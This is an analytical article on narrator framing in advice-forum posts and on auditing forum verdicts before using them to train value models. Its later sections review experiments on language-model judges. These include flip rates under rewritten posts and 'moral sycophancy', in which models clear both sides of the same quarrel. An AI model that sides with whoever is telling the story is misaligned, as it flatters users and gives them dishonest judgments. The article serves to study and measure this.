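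| Reported support | the sister and the roommates | that the narrator claims it, but not what those people heard |
| Omission | the promises and the other offer of help | usually nothing |

Of the ways a narrator can shape an account, wording, emphasis and order are the easiest to detect and the only ones an editor can change without touching a factual claim. Changing them can still distort the account. If a friend really did scream for ten minutes, "went ballistic" is a fair summary, and "complained" would be slanted in her favor.

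Claimed motives can be excuses or justifications. *An Attributional Approach to Accounts and Sanctions for Criminal Violence* defines an excuse as admitting that the act was wrong while denying full responsibility, and a justification as accepting responsibility while denying that the act was wrong. In the moving-day post, the brutal week works as an excuse and the worry about being no use to anyone works as a justification. Readers can argue about whether a possible backache is a good enough reason to cancel, but they have to take the excuse on trust. According to the same paper, such explanations affect punishment less for serious offenses than for minor infractions. If the same is true of blame, excuses can make more difference on a forum about canceled plans than in a criminal court.

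When a narrator says their sister agrees with them, her agreement is usually not independent evidence. She probably heard the same version as the forum, and if so, her agreement shows only that the version is persuasive. Unless a narrator's supporters saw the conflict, someone building a model from forum verdicts can reasonably treat their approval as framing rather than moral content.

A post occasionally shows signs that the narrator left something out. The friend's fury makes little sense given what the post reports. In the 1990 study, perpetrators tended to see an overreaction where victims saw the last of many provocations, so a careful reader might ask what happened earlier. But some people do overreact, and a model that treated every angry opponent as a sign of a missing fact would be unfair to narrators who describe such people accurately.

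### Why people post

Most quarrels never reach a forum. People have no reason to ask about a quarrel if they handled it well and nobody criticized them, and they won't ask if they behaved badly but haven't thought about it. Those who do post have probably been accused of something, or feel unsure, or want support against someone. We should therefore expect a corpus of these posts to underrepresent clear cases of good and bad conduct, especially unreflective wrongdoing, which may be the conduct a value model most needs to recognize.

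Why someone posts can also affect how they tell the story. Hodgins and Leibeskind (2003) cite earlier research in which German teachers and students responded to severe reproach with defensive accounts. In their own work, severe reproach made men's accounts more defensive and women's less so. An accusation may therefore both prompt someone to post and change how they write the post.

Posting out of doubt can make framing and conduct seem related, just as posting out of guilt made guilt and conduct seem related in the earlier example of 100 quarrels. Suppose there are 400 quarrels, and the narrator acted wrongly in half of them. Among both the narrators who acted wrongly and those who didn't, half habitually excuse themselves and half tell things plainly, so there are 100 quarrels of each combination. Suppose also that people post only when they are in doubt, and that the narrators who acted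 wrongly and excuse themselves have mostly talked themselves out of any doubt.

| | Excusing narrators who post | Plain narrators who post |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong act | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Acceptable act | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

Among all 400 quarrels, framing is unrelated to conduct. Among the 120 posts, 75% of the plain accounts report a wrong act (60 of 80), compared with 50% of the excusing ones (20 of 40). A model trained on this forum could learn to treat excuses as a sign of good behavior.

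If people post to win support instead, the pattern can reverse. Suppose 60 of the excusing narrators who acted wrongly post, but only 20 of the plain narrators who acted wrongly do, and the other row stays the same. Then 75% of the excusing posts report a wrong act, compared with 50% of the plain ones. A real forum attracts both kinds of poster, so an analyst can't work out the direction of the association by reasoning alone. Settling it would require data on the quarrels that nobody posted.

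Neither pattern would bias an audit with perfect conduct labels, because the patterns change how many posts are in each cell of the table, not how readers respond to them. Real labels are coarser, so acts with the same label can differ in severity. People who always have an excuse may not doubt themselves enough to post until they have done something seriously wrong. The excusing posts labeled "wrong act" would then report worse acts, on average, than the plain posts with that label, and comparing the two would understate how much excuses help.

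### Invented and machine-written posts

Some conflicts described on advice forums never happened. Reagle (2025), in *Dear Internet, Am I the Asshole?*, traces advice hoaxes back to 1693, when Elkanah Settle fooled the editors of *The Athenian Mercury* with a letter under a false name. In a 1991 survey, most newspaper editors believed they often received bogus submissions. On Reddit, a writer called CartoonsHateHer published a "troll handbook" in 2020 that recounts 77 hoaxes across 16 forums. Hoaxers may be drawn by the audience, since YouTube channels, TikTok accounts and podcasts retell the best stories to millions more people.

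Reagle doesn't estimate what share of posts are invented. An estimate would need a random sample of posts and some way to establish which were true. Counting known hoaxes isn't enough, because they are mostly those that failed or whose writers confessed. Software that detects machine-written text doesn't solve this either, because it could flag a true story that a chatbot had tidied up and miss an invented one that somebody typed by hand.

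A builder can still test how much the unknown share of hoaxes would matter. In the earlier example of a thousand invented posts, excuses lowered blame for a wrong act from 80% to 60%. Suppose the forum also had 100 hoaxes, written to provoke, in which an outrageous narrator makes feeble excuses and 95% of readers blame them. The blame rate for wrong acts with excuses would rise from 60% to 67%, because that group would now have 335 blaming verdicts for 500 posts. The apparent benefit of making excuses would shrink from 20 points to 13, although readers treat real narrators exactly as before. Hoaxes that flattered their narrators would instead increase the apparent benefit.

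Hoaxes do less damage to the other target quantity, the verdict on reported content under a stated framing. Readers who believe an invented story still reveal how they judge the conduct in it, much as they would with a case in an ethics class. The verdicts become unreliable when readers suspect a fake and vote for the funniest reply. Too many hoaxes would also skew the training data toward dramatic events, such as switched babies and ruined weddings, and away from the ordinary quarrels that most people have.

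Machine writing is a separate problem, because a narrator with a real conflict can ask a chatbot to draft the post or make it more sympathetic. The post then describes real conduct in a tone that is partly the chatbot's. Remorse in such a post is even weaker evidence of the narrator's attitude than remorse in a post written without help, and even a poor storyteller can now produce a skillful account. Chatbots may also make accounts more alike in style, which would leave an auditor fewer plain ones to compare with the polished ones. Deleting every post that looks machine-written would remove hoaxes written by chatbots, but also true stories from people who wanted help with their English.

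The Scruples posts, and nearly all of those that Hou and colleagues collected, predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so few of them could have been written with it. Someone who builds a corpus from newer posts can run the same analysis on older ones to see whether the result changes, though the forum's readers and rules may also have changed in that time.

### Whether the forum keeps narrators honest

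A defender of forum data could reply that narrators are limited in how they can shape their accounts. To ask the question in the title, they have to name something they did that might be wrong. Moderators can remove a false story, and readers enjoy finding flaws in one. In 2022 a woman wrote on several Reddit forums that a hospital had sent her home with the wrong baby. Reagle recounts that within 51 days the family had supposedly retested their genes, hired a lawyer and a private investigator, found their biological child, settled with the hospital and started adoption proceedings. A commenter compared the story to a television series cramming everything into its last episode. Moderators removed her posts and tagged one of them as a suspected fake.

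People also often admit fault. Gonzales, Haugen and Manning (1992), in *Explaining our sins*, asked participants to imagine that they had caused a mishap and to write a reply to the victim's reproach. Concessions were the most common kind of reply overall. Simply Psychology's *Betrayers usually accept personal responsibility for their actions* describes a study in which people who had betrayed a partner or friend overwhelmingly took responsibility and seldom blamed the victim. These findings are good evidence against the idea that wrongdoers mostly deny everything, but weaker evidence about forums, because people may concede to a victim whose forgiveness they want and still defend themselves to strangers. People can also take responsibility sincerely and still leave things out, for example by admitting they were wrong to shout without mentioning that they also shoved someone.

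Rules may affect how people tell a story. Tversky and Marsh cite a study in which people used verbatim quotations only when told to be accurate, and not when their task was to entertain. But participants still distorted the story in the Stillwell and Baumeister experiment that asked some of them for accuracy, and they had less at stake than forum narrators because their role in the story was imagined.

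Narrators can also anticipate skeptical readers. In another study that Tversky and Marsh cite, speakers shifted their description of a person toward their audience's opinion. A narrator who knows that the forum dislikes self-justification has a reason to sound fair and admit to some small fault, which improves the tone of the account without making it more complete. Moderators and commenters are best at catching what is implausible or obviously loaded. Someone reading the moving-day post might object to "went ballistic", or even ask whether the narrator had promised to help, but hardly anyone would ask about the other person whose offer the friend had turned down.

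## Auditing a corpus for framing that tracks the verdict

Before training on forum verdicts, a developer can check how well framing alone predicts them. The audit has five steps: recovering each account as the narrator first posted it, removing anything else that reveals the verdict, measuring the framing, relating the measurements to the verdicts, and training classifiers only on the measurements. The order matters because a mistake in an early step can look like a framing effect in a later one.

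### Edits and other leaks

A narrator who gets many YTA replies might edit the post to add "EDIT: ok, I hear you, I'll apologize to her", and anyone who downloads the post later gets that sentence along with the story. A model can then learn to predict the verdict from the edit instead of from the conduct. This is *leakage*, where the input contains information that exists only because of the answer.

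*Author as Character and Narrator* (Giorgi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared 38,060 posts with YTA or NTA verdicts. Of the 2,726 words and symbols tested, "edit" had the strongest association with YTA, with a Cohen's *d* of 0.24 (the difference between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations). The colon, which often follows "edit", scored 0.16, and "thanks" scored 0.11.

*Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (Stagkos Efstathiadis, Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2022) analyzes a corpus with the same leak. In a random sample of 5,000 posts, 869 contained "edit", and readers blamed the narrator in 305 of those (35%), compared with about 25% of posts overall. The pattern-finding software still listed "edit" as a sign of a blameless narrator, because readers cleared the narrator in most posts containing it, as they did in most posts overall. The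 paper notes this problem, but an auditor who reads only the software's labels could miss it, so it is safer to compare each feature's blame rate with the rate for the whole corpus.

The best remedy is to use the original text of each post, which a bot on the forum saves in a comment. Lourie and colleagues took the unedited Scruples accounts from these comments and dropped any post whose copy they couldn't find. An auditor who does the same should check whether the dropped posts drew more blame than the rest, since losing them would then change the mix of conduct in the corpus. Where no copy exists, cutting the text at the first "edit" or "update" removes the marked changes, but narrators can also rewrite a sentence without saying so. The auditor can compare posts that survive in both versions to see how common these unmarked changes are and whether blamed narrators make more of them.

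Leaked text can distort other measurements too. Giorgi and colleagues associate "realize", "admit" and "feedback", among other words, with YTA. Some narrators probably used these words when telling the story, and others in edits answering commenters. Neither Giorgi and colleagues nor the 2021 study of grammar discussed below describes removing edits, so both sets of results may partly reflect leaked text.

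Verdicts can get into the data in other ways. A narrator may quote the replies ("everyone's saying YTA") or post the same story twice, which can put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. A quick way to look for leaks is to fit a word-count model, list the words that best predict the verdict, and read some of the posts that contain them. Anyone who trains on comments needs a similar precaution. Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues erased the labels from about 600,000 comments before training a model to predict those labels.

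### Measuring the framing

In *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, Zhou, Smith and Lee (2021) measured framing through grammar. They collected 22,795 posts with YTA or NTA verdicts from the same six months as Scruples. Their software tagged first-person passives ("I was removed from the bridal party") and the roles people play in each clause. The *agent* performs the action and the *patient* is the person it most affects, so in "he called me names" the narrator is the patient.

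The predictions for both features came from laboratory research. People tend to blame agents and excuse patients, so narrators who appear mostly as agents should get more YTA verdicts. Victims seemed more responsible when they were the subject of a passive sentence ("X was threatened by Y"), so first-person passives should also be associated with YTA verdicts.

Zhou and colleagues checked the tagger by hand on 500 posts, and 98.4% of the passives it found were real. The hand check doesn't show how many passives it missed, so they relied on pattern searches for that. About 89% of the first-person agent and patient tags they checked were correct.

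Word lists are easier to apply but need more checking. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, examined three lists that map words to moral concerns such as care and authority. On forum posts, the number of matches correlated with text length (0.59, 0.72 and 0.98 for the three lists), and dividing by length removed the correlation. NTA posts in Zhou and colleagues' corpus average 384 tokens (roughly, words) and YTA posts 333, so almost any raw count there would look like a sign of innocence. One of the lists also counts "father" toward authority and "mother" toward care, whatever the parent did. Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking a list's coverage and accuracy before interpreting any totals.

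Language models can label a whole account instead of counting its parts, but their labels may mix how the story is told with what was done. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025) includes an annotated story in which a pupil turns down a classmate's birthday cake, sits out the group photo and later apologizes. The annotation labels the narrator a "clown" who reinterprets a celebration around personal preferences. This label describes the telling, but the evidence given for it is largely what the pupil did. An auditor who used such a label as a framing feature would also be measuring some of the moral content. Before relying on a model's label, it makes sense to test whether it changes when the same event is told differently and stays the same when different events are told in the same manner.

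### Relating framing to verdicts

Zhou and colleagues report that first-person passives made up 45.8% of all passives in NTA posts and 37.4% in YTA posts, the opposite of what the laboratory work predicted. However, these percentages seem to be mislabeled. Their table gives an overall share of 42.4%, but they also report that 30.5% of passives were first-person, and the share in the hand-checked sample was 29.5% (199 of 675). They report an average of 1.39 passives per post, and 1.39 × 0.305 is 0.424, so the table probably shows the number of first-person passives per post.

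If so, much of the difference comes from post length. Dividing by the average lengths gives 1.19 first-person passives per thousand tokens in NTA posts and 1.12 in YTA posts, which shrinks the gap from 22% to 6%. An auditor should recompute this result before relying on it.

The differences in roles were in the direction the theory predicted, but they were small. The narrator was the agent in 50.2% of agent mentions in YTA posts and 48.2% in NTA posts, and the patient in 23.2% and 23.8% of patient mentions, respectively. A typical post has about 35 agent mentions, so a two-point difference is less than one mention per post.

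The *p*-value for the agent result in YTA posts is nevertheless around 10<sup>−26</sup>. With some 800,000 agent mentions in the corpus, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant. The *p*-value is also too small because the test treats the mentions as independent, although each narrator supplied dozens of them. Resampling whole posts would give a fairer estimate of the uncertainty.

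Giorgi and colleagues mostly used word lists and considered only posts of at least 500 words. A negative *d* in the table means that the feature was more common in NTA posts.

| Feature | Frequent examples | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Insight words | know, feel, think | 0.22 |
| Tentative words | if, or, some | 0.18 |
| "I" words | I, my, me | −0.17 |
| Family words | mom, family, dad | −0.24 |

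NTA posts also tended to have more concrete language and verbs that give the narrator more agency. The paper plots these two effects but does not report their values. All the effects are small. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a *d* of 0.22 means that a randomly chosen YTA post has more insight words than a randomly chosen NTA post about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Giorgi and colleagues suggest that narrators who write "I" may seem more accountable. But the category also includes "my", which has a *d* of −0.27, the largest of any word. "Mom", "dad", "family" and "parents" come next, and "I" isn't in the top ten. Much of the effect may be due to topic, since people write "my mom" in posts about quarrels with their mothers, where forum readers tend to side with the narrator.

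Comparing posts about similar conflicts would help to separate the two. One way to sort the posts comes from Hou and colleagues, who prompted a language model to identify the person the narrator is mainly in conflict with and to classify the relationship by who that person is, not by what the quarrel is about. The prompt allows the model to give age and gender only where the post states them. If "I" words were still associated with NTA verdicts in quarrels with a parent, topic would be a less likely explanation, although two quarrels with a parent can involve very different conduct.

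An audit that tests many features will turn up false positives. If none of the 2,726 words were related to the verdict, about 136 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Giorgi and colleagues corrected for this. An auditor can also search for features in one half of the corpus and test them in the other.

### Why the studies disagree about agency

Zhou and colleagues found narrators acting as agents slightly more often in YTA posts, while Giorgi and colleagues found more narrator agency in NTA posts. The two results are compatible because the teams measured different things. Zhou and colleagues counted how often the agent is the narrator rather than someone else. Giorgi and colleagues scored the kind of action, using a list of 2,146 verbs in which "decided" counts as high agency and "needed" as low.

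Measuring the narrator's share of the agents in a story can rank two narrators differently from measuring the agency of their verbs. One narrator writes, "I doubted her story. I needed the money. She laughed." Two of the three agents are the narrator, but "doubted" and "needed" are low in agency. Another writes, "I decided to leave. She shouted and he swore." Only one of the three agents is the narrator, but "decided" is high in agency.

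Different measures can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because Xi and Singh scored agency with the same kind of verb list as Giorgi and colleagues and got the opposite sign. The two studies also found opposite effects for other features. Xi and Singh report odds ratios. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of a YTA verdict multiply when a feature rises by one unit, so values above 1 mean more blame.

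| Feature | Giorgi and colleagues | Xi and Singh (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Agency of the narrator's verbs | less blame | more blame (2.00) |
| First-person words | less blame | more blame (1.45, not significant) |
| Tentative or hedging words | more blame | less blame (0.66) |
| Negative sentiment | less blame | more blame (3.18) |

Some of these rows compare different word lists, and the analyses also differ. Giorgi and colleagues related each feature to the verdict separately, but Xi and Singh took their odds ratios from a model that included many features together, some of which overlap heavily. Their odds ratio for agency therefore compares posts that are alike on the other features, including how often the narrator is the agent. Adding those features can reverse the direction of the association, much as it did for excuses in the thousand invented posts. Xi and Singh also took their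 *p*-values from separate rank correlations, so a small *p*-value in their tables doesn't show that the odds ratio beside it is reliable.

The studies also used different posts. Giorgi and colleagues kept only long ones, and 76.5% of them were NTA. Xi and Singh filtered by replies and agreement, and about 62% of their posts were NTA. These filters could change which styles go with blame. Finding out which difference matters would require running both analyses on the same posts. Until then, an auditor shouldn't treat "high agency" as either a flattering or a damaging style.

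### Classifiers that see only the framing

Testing features one at a time can miss patterns that combine several of them. The last step is therefore to train a classifier on the framing features, without the posts' words, and test how well it predicts verdicts for new posts. Zhou and colleagues did this with a linear model (logistic regression) and a more flexible one (a random forest). The scores below are macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for YTA and NTA so the more common verdict doesn't dominate.

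| What the classifier sees | Linear model | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always predicts NTA) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Length of the post | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Length and passives | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Length and roles | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 43,110 features based on words and word pairs | 0.62 | 0.58 |

In the random forest, eight features for length and roles score almost as well as 43,110 features based on words. But length alone scores 0.53 to 0.55, and adding roles raises the score by only 0.01, which is hard to tell from chance with a test set of about 4,560 posts. The comparison therefore doesn't show that framing carries most of the signal.

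Length is not clearly a matter of framing either. An account may be long because it contains more excuses or because the other party did more things worth reporting. Roles are also ambiguous, since someone who shoved their brother will be the agent of the sentence describing it in any honest account. The table shows that simple features predict verdicts a little, but not that those features come from how the story is told.

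The style-only boosted decision trees that Lourie and colleagues tried on Scruples seem to give a different answer. Their macro F1 was 0.162, compared with 0.161 for a baseline that used only the label frequencies. These scores aren't comparable with Zhou and colleagues' much higher 0.56, because the tasks differ. Scruples has five labels, and a classifier that always answers NTA scores zero on the other four. Zhou and colleagues had two labels and weighted them equally in training, which pushes a classifier to use weak evidence.

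A logistic regression on the words themselves also failed on this measure, as it had on cross-entropy. It scored 0.192, while picking labels at random according to their frequencies scored 0.191. A fine-tuned language model scored 0.305 on the same posts, so the words contained a signal that the logistic regression missed.

F1 can also miss a real but weak signal. Suppose one style of telling raises the chance of a YTA verdict from 25% to 35%. NTA is still the better guess for every post, so a classifier that has learned the pattern perfectly gives the same answers as one that has learned nothing. Cross-entropy, which uses the predicted probabilities, would show the difference, as would the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random YTA post above a random NTA post. Zhou and colleagues' linear model had an AUC of 0.576 with length alone, 0.587 with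 roles added and 0.667 with words.

An auditor should start with a model that has only length and topic, add the framing features, and report how much the prediction improves on new posts. Planting a known signal helps check whether a null result is believable. For example, inserting a neutral phrase into 60% of YTA posts and 50% of NTA posts should give an AUC of about 0.55 from that phrase alone. A classifier that can't detect the phrase wouldn't detect a framing effect of that size either. Lourie and colleagues tested their simple models on an artificially easy dataset, which shows that the code worked but not that it could detect a faint pattern.

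Classifiers with richer features do better but are harder to interpret. Xi and Singh found that their classifier's F1 fell from 0.65 to 0.49 when they removed what they call psycholinguistic features. These include agency and emotion, but also words about harm and betrayal, which describe conduct as much as style. The size of the drop is also suspicious, because the reduced model still had the words of the posts but did no better than guessing, while Zhou and colleagues scored 0.58 to 0.62 using words alone.

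### What a correlation leaves open

Suppose an audit of 300 posts finds that framing predicts verdicts. Half the narrators write mainly about what they did, and readers blame 60% of them. The other half write mainly about what happened to them, and readers blame 40% of them. Two quite different forums could produce these figures.

| | Self-focused posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Forum A: wrong acts | 100 posts, 80% blame | 50 posts, 80% blame |
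| Forum A: acceptable acts | 50 posts, 20% blame | 100 posts, 20% blame |
| Forum B: wrong acts | 75 posts, 90% blame | 75 posts, 70% blame |
| Forum B: acceptable acts | 75 posts, 30% blame | 75 posts, 10% blame |

On Forum A, readers ignore the framing, and it predicts their verdicts only because people who acted wrongly have more of their own actions to report. On Forum B, framing is unrelated to conduct but shifts every verdict by 20 points. A classifier that sees only the framing is right 60% of the time on both forums, so its accuracy can't show whether framing influenced the verdicts. A builder who corrected Forum A for framing would remove evidence about conduct.

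Zhou and colleagues also caution that narrators who believe they are guilty may describe events differently, and that commenters may respond to that self-blame more than to what the narrator did. If so, changing "I" to "we" would not change the verdict as long as the narrator still sounded guilty. Some narrators, they add, may choose their pronouns deliberately to look less guilty. Zhou and colleagues still conclude that the manner of description "does appear to influence how blame is assigned", which is more than their correlations can support.

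Adjusting for conduct would help only if conduct were measured well. Giorgi and colleagues tried to represent the sequence of events by grouping verbs by where they tend to occur in a story, and the result had no significant relation to the verdict. What people did surely matters to forum readers, so the measure must have missed most of it, and adjusting for that measure would remove little of the confounding. Giorgi and colleagues concede that the line between style and content is unclear in places. They suggest changing the verbs in existing posts and asking new readers to judge them. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) includes a prompt for a related test on language models, in which a post is retold in the third person with every material fact kept.

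## Testing readers and models with the events held fixed

The audit couldn't distinguish Forum A, where readers ignored the framing, from Forum B, where it shifted every verdict by 20 points, but an experiment can. Researchers would take a self-focused post about a wrong act, rewrite it to dwell on what happened to the narrator while keeping every reported event, and ask new readers for verdicts. On Forum A, 80% of readers would blame the narrator in either version, while on Forum B the share would fall from 90% to 70%.

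Researchers can run the same experiment on language models, but the results show how framing affects the models tested, not how it affects forum readers. Forum readers supply the labels, so if framing sways them, its effect is in the corpus before anyone trains a model. A chatbot may respond to different changes in framing than those readers do.

### Flips, shifts and the noise floor

The simplest result to report is the *flip rate*, the share of accounts that get a different verdict after the change. Some verdicts would flip even without the change, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A model can return NTA for an account and then YTA for the same text. The *noise floor* is the flip rate when the judge gets the same text again, and only a flip rate above it is evidence that the change mattered.

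A flip rate doesn't show which way the verdicts moved. If a rewrite moves 12 accounts in 100 from blame to no blame and 12 others the opposite way, the flip rate is 24% but the average blame is unchanged. That judge is unreliable but doesn't favor either style of telling. The net shift corresponds to the effect of framing with content fixed, one of the two target quantities defined earlier, so an auditor should report it along with the flip rate.

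A flip rate can also miss a large effect. On the forum of a thousand invented posts, excuses lowered blame for a wrong act from 80% to 60%. Most readers still blamed the narrator, so the majority verdict would not flip. Flips mostly happen to accounts already close to the line between two verdicts. Comparing the share of readers who blame the narrator, or a model's predicted probability of blame, avoids this problem.

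### Human readers

People remember a story they have just judged, and someone who sees both versions may try to be consistent. Researchers can instead assign readers to versions at random and compare the share in each group who blame the narrator. Chance differences between the groups then add noise, which is large for a single account. Detecting a drop in blame from 50% to 40% takes about 385 readers per version, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size. An auditor who wants the average effect for a forum can get a better estimate by spreading the same readers over many accounts.

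The experiments on "she broke the vase", described earlier, are good evidence that wording can increase the blame people assign. But they did not use forum posts, so they don't show how much framing changes a forum's verdicts.

A test on forum posts could also guide the choice of a standard framing. Suppose readers blamed narrators less when they read the same stories in the third person. A builder who converted every account to the third person would then treat narrators alike, but would also choose a lenient standard.

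### Eleven ways to alter a post

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the largest of these tests on language models. They used posts from January to March 2025, partly to reduce the chance that the posts were in the models' training data. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced 11 altered versions of each post. Three were surface edits, such as changing the weather, six added a persuasive cue, usually a single sentence, and two changed the viewpoint. Four other models each judged every version once, giving 129,156 judgments. The researchers compared each judgment with the same model's most common verdict in three readings of the original post.

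The table shows the percentage of verdicts that flipped. The second column is the noise floor that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, which is the percentage of original posts on which a model's three readings did not all agree.

| Judge | Three readings disagree | Surface edits | Persuasive cues | Viewpoint changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 12.1 | 17.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 10.7 | 22.8 |
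| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 30.2 |
| All four | 8.3 | 7.5 | 10.8 | 24.3 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effects of surface edits are within the noise, but their flip rates and noise floors measure different things. DeepSeek changed its verdict on 8.2% of edited posts, which is below its noise floor of 13.4% on unedited ones. If a model gives its usual verdict on a post 90% of the time and one other verdict the rest of the time, three readings will fail to agree 27% of the time, but a fourth will differ from the majority of the first three only 12% of the time. A flip rate should be compared with the second of these rates.

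When only two verdicts compete, the like-for-like noise floor is between a third and two-thirds of the rate of disagreement among three readings. For the four models together, that would be roughly 3% to 6% instead of 8.3%. Surface edits therefore probably have a small effect, and the effect of persuasive cues is further above the noise than it seems.

Verdicts flipped more often on some posts than on others. When a model had originally blamed only the other party, 8.9% of its verdicts flipped. When it had blamed nobody, the rate was much higher, though the paper gives it as 30.2% in one place and 54.0% in another. Flips were also more common after a post was changed if the model's verdict on it already varied between readings. An auditor who tested only clear-cut posts, like those in ETHICS with 95% agreement, would therefore find few flips and might conclude that framing hardly matters.

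All of this assumes that the rewrites kept the events fixed. Two reviewers checked 100 of them and agreed that every one preserved the core conflict. They also looked for unintended changes, which one reviewer found in 19 rewrites and the other in 8. Their rate of agreement implies that they both flagged the same rewrite only once, about as often as chance would produce. The check therefore supports the claim that the conflicts stayed the same, but not the stricter claim that only the intended feature changed.

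### What changed along with the viewpoint

The rewrites and the instructions to the judges changed several things besides viewpoint, so the viewpoint result is weaker evidence than it seems that models respond to how a story is told.

| | Original | First-person version | Third-person version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator appears as | "I" | "I" | "the main person" |
| Forum vocabulary in the post | kept | removed | removed |
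| Judge's instructions name the forum | yes | no | no |
| Label for a narrator at fault | YTA | At_Fault | Main_At_Fault |
| Verdicts that flipped | – | 21.3% | 27.3% |

The posts were already in the first person, so the first-person version barely changed the viewpoint, but it still flipped 21.3% of verdicts. Most of the "viewpoint" effect therefore appeared without a change of voice. The extra six percentage points for the third-person version are a better guide to the effect of voice, although the rewriting instructions for that version also required a neutral description of the events, which could have removed loaded words.

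Changing the instructions alone can have an effect of this size. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers left 100 posts unaltered and asked for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it, which changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions to the system message, the part of a prompt that sets a model's general behavior, changed 22.5%. These rates would probably be lower for the whole collection, because the researchers balanced the sample across verdicts and so included a larger share of posts whose verdicts change easily. They are still high enough that the new instructions could explain much of the 21.3%.

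Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three sets of instructions for 67.8% of the test items, and extended reasoning raised that to only 69.2%. When the researchers gave the models only the post, with no request for a verdict, the share of responses that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Part of that fall may be a measurement problem, because another model had to infer a verdict from each free-form reply. In a validation sample, that model found no verdict in 40% of replies, while human raters found none in 15% to 19%.

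The net shift from the viewpoint changes was much smaller than the flip rate. Among the flips that changed whether the narrator was to blame at all, 1,852 went toward blame and 1,254 away from it. Across about 23,500 judgments, the share blaming the narrator rose by roughly 2.5 percentage points.

A cleaner test would keep the instructions and labels identical and change one thing at a time. One version would remove the forum's vocabulary but keep the "I", and another would change only the grammatical person. The same judge would assess both, along with an untouched copy to measure the noise floor.

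### Cues that help and cues that backfire

The six persuasive cues include both framing and moral content. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" reports the narrator's earlier conduct, and "They've done this kind of thing before" accuses the other party of something. Either could change a fair judge's verdict. "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" is closer to framing, because those people had probably heard only the narrator's version. This kind of reported disapproval moved verdicts toward blaming the narrator by 4.3 points, the largest shift among the cues.

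Three of the cues were supposed to help the narrator: asserting innocence, reporting other people's support and describing the other party's bad habits. Together, they increased blame instead. Across roughly 35,000 judgments, the paper counts 1,404 flips toward blaming the narrator and 938 toward clearing them, a net rise in blame of about 1.3 percentage points.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the 1.9-point rise in blame after self-justification occurs because models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defense as a reason for distrust. That fits the case of the girlfriend's tea, but the rewriting instructions allow another explanation. The instructions required Gemini to remove or replace anything in the post that contradicted the new sentence, such as an admission of having overreacted. In one post, Gemini deleted "I felt bad for blowing up" and added a statement that the narrator's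 response was justified. Judges may have reacted to the missing regret instead of the added defense.

Suppose a post is rewritten to replace the narrator's regret with a self-defense. If removing the regret raises blame by three points and adding the defense lowers it by one, the rewrite raises blame by two points. The defense would then appear to increase blame when it actually reduces it. Separating the two effects requires four versions of each post: one with only the regret, one with only the defense, one with both and one with neither.

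The cues in which narrators condemned themselves belonged to a group that also pushed verdicts toward blame. If confessing and denying fault both increase blame, judges might be focusing more on the narrator's conduct just because a sentence drew attention to it. A sentence that raises the question of fault without answering it would help test this.

The result gives model builders a reason not to assume that self-serving framing always succeeds. Raising the predicted blame for every account in which the narrator defends their own conduct would be the wrong correction for judges who already distrust such defenses. Only tests on people can show whether forum readers share that distrust.

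### The same quarrel from the other side

Another kind of test changes who tells the story. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 1,591 forum posts in which readers had judged the narrator not at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's side. They then asked 11 models to answer only YTA or NTA to each account. Since NTA blames the other party, the two narrators in a quarrel can't both deserve it. On average, the models answered NTA to both in 48% of cases.

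One pair concerns a daughter who refused to help her mother after the mother told her, "You know nothing". In the retelling, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it during an argument about birth control. Gemini blamed only the mother, while GPT-4o blamed neither.

Cheng and colleagues call this *moral sycophancy*, meaning that a model affirms whichever side the user is on. The paired design has an advantage over comparing models with the forum, because a model that disagrees with forum readers may just have different values, but a model with any consistent view of the quarrel should not clear both parties. The limited choice of answers weakens this argument somewhat, because a judge who thinks nobody did wrong has to answer NTA twice.

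The 48% also needs a baseline. A model that cleared 70% of narrators at random would clear both sides 49% of the time. A model that blamed everyone would get the best possible score, 0%, although its verdicts would be just as inconsistent. Reporting all four outcomes is more informative: both cleared, both blamed, only the expected party blamed, and only the wrong party blamed.

The retellings are a bigger concern. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week course project, found that 52% of them had lost important details. Restricting the test to faithful retellings lowered the measured rate of moral sycophancy by 13 points, though it remained substantial. The project is small, but the direction of the result makes sense. If the retelling leaves out the worst thing the wrongdoer did, a judge who clears that narrator may be judging the account correctly.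 GPT-4o would then have left out the kind of detail that real wrongdoers leave out, and no judge working from one account could recover it.

For the same reason, it is hard to know how well people would do. Cheng and colleagues write that humans would endorse only one side of such a conflict. That is plausible for someone who sees both accounts, but forum readers see only one, and two separate groups of readers might well find two persuasive narrators not at fault. Paired accounts written by the real parties would be better evidence and could also be used to check a corrected model.

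### Newer models and their settings

Newer models still clear both sides, and some do so often. Klem and Peters (2026) collected verdicts on 1,000 of the same pairs for *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They tested each model through the programming interface (API) that developers use and, in May 2026, through the public chat website. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the model cleared both narrators.

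| Model | API | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1 | 20.9 |
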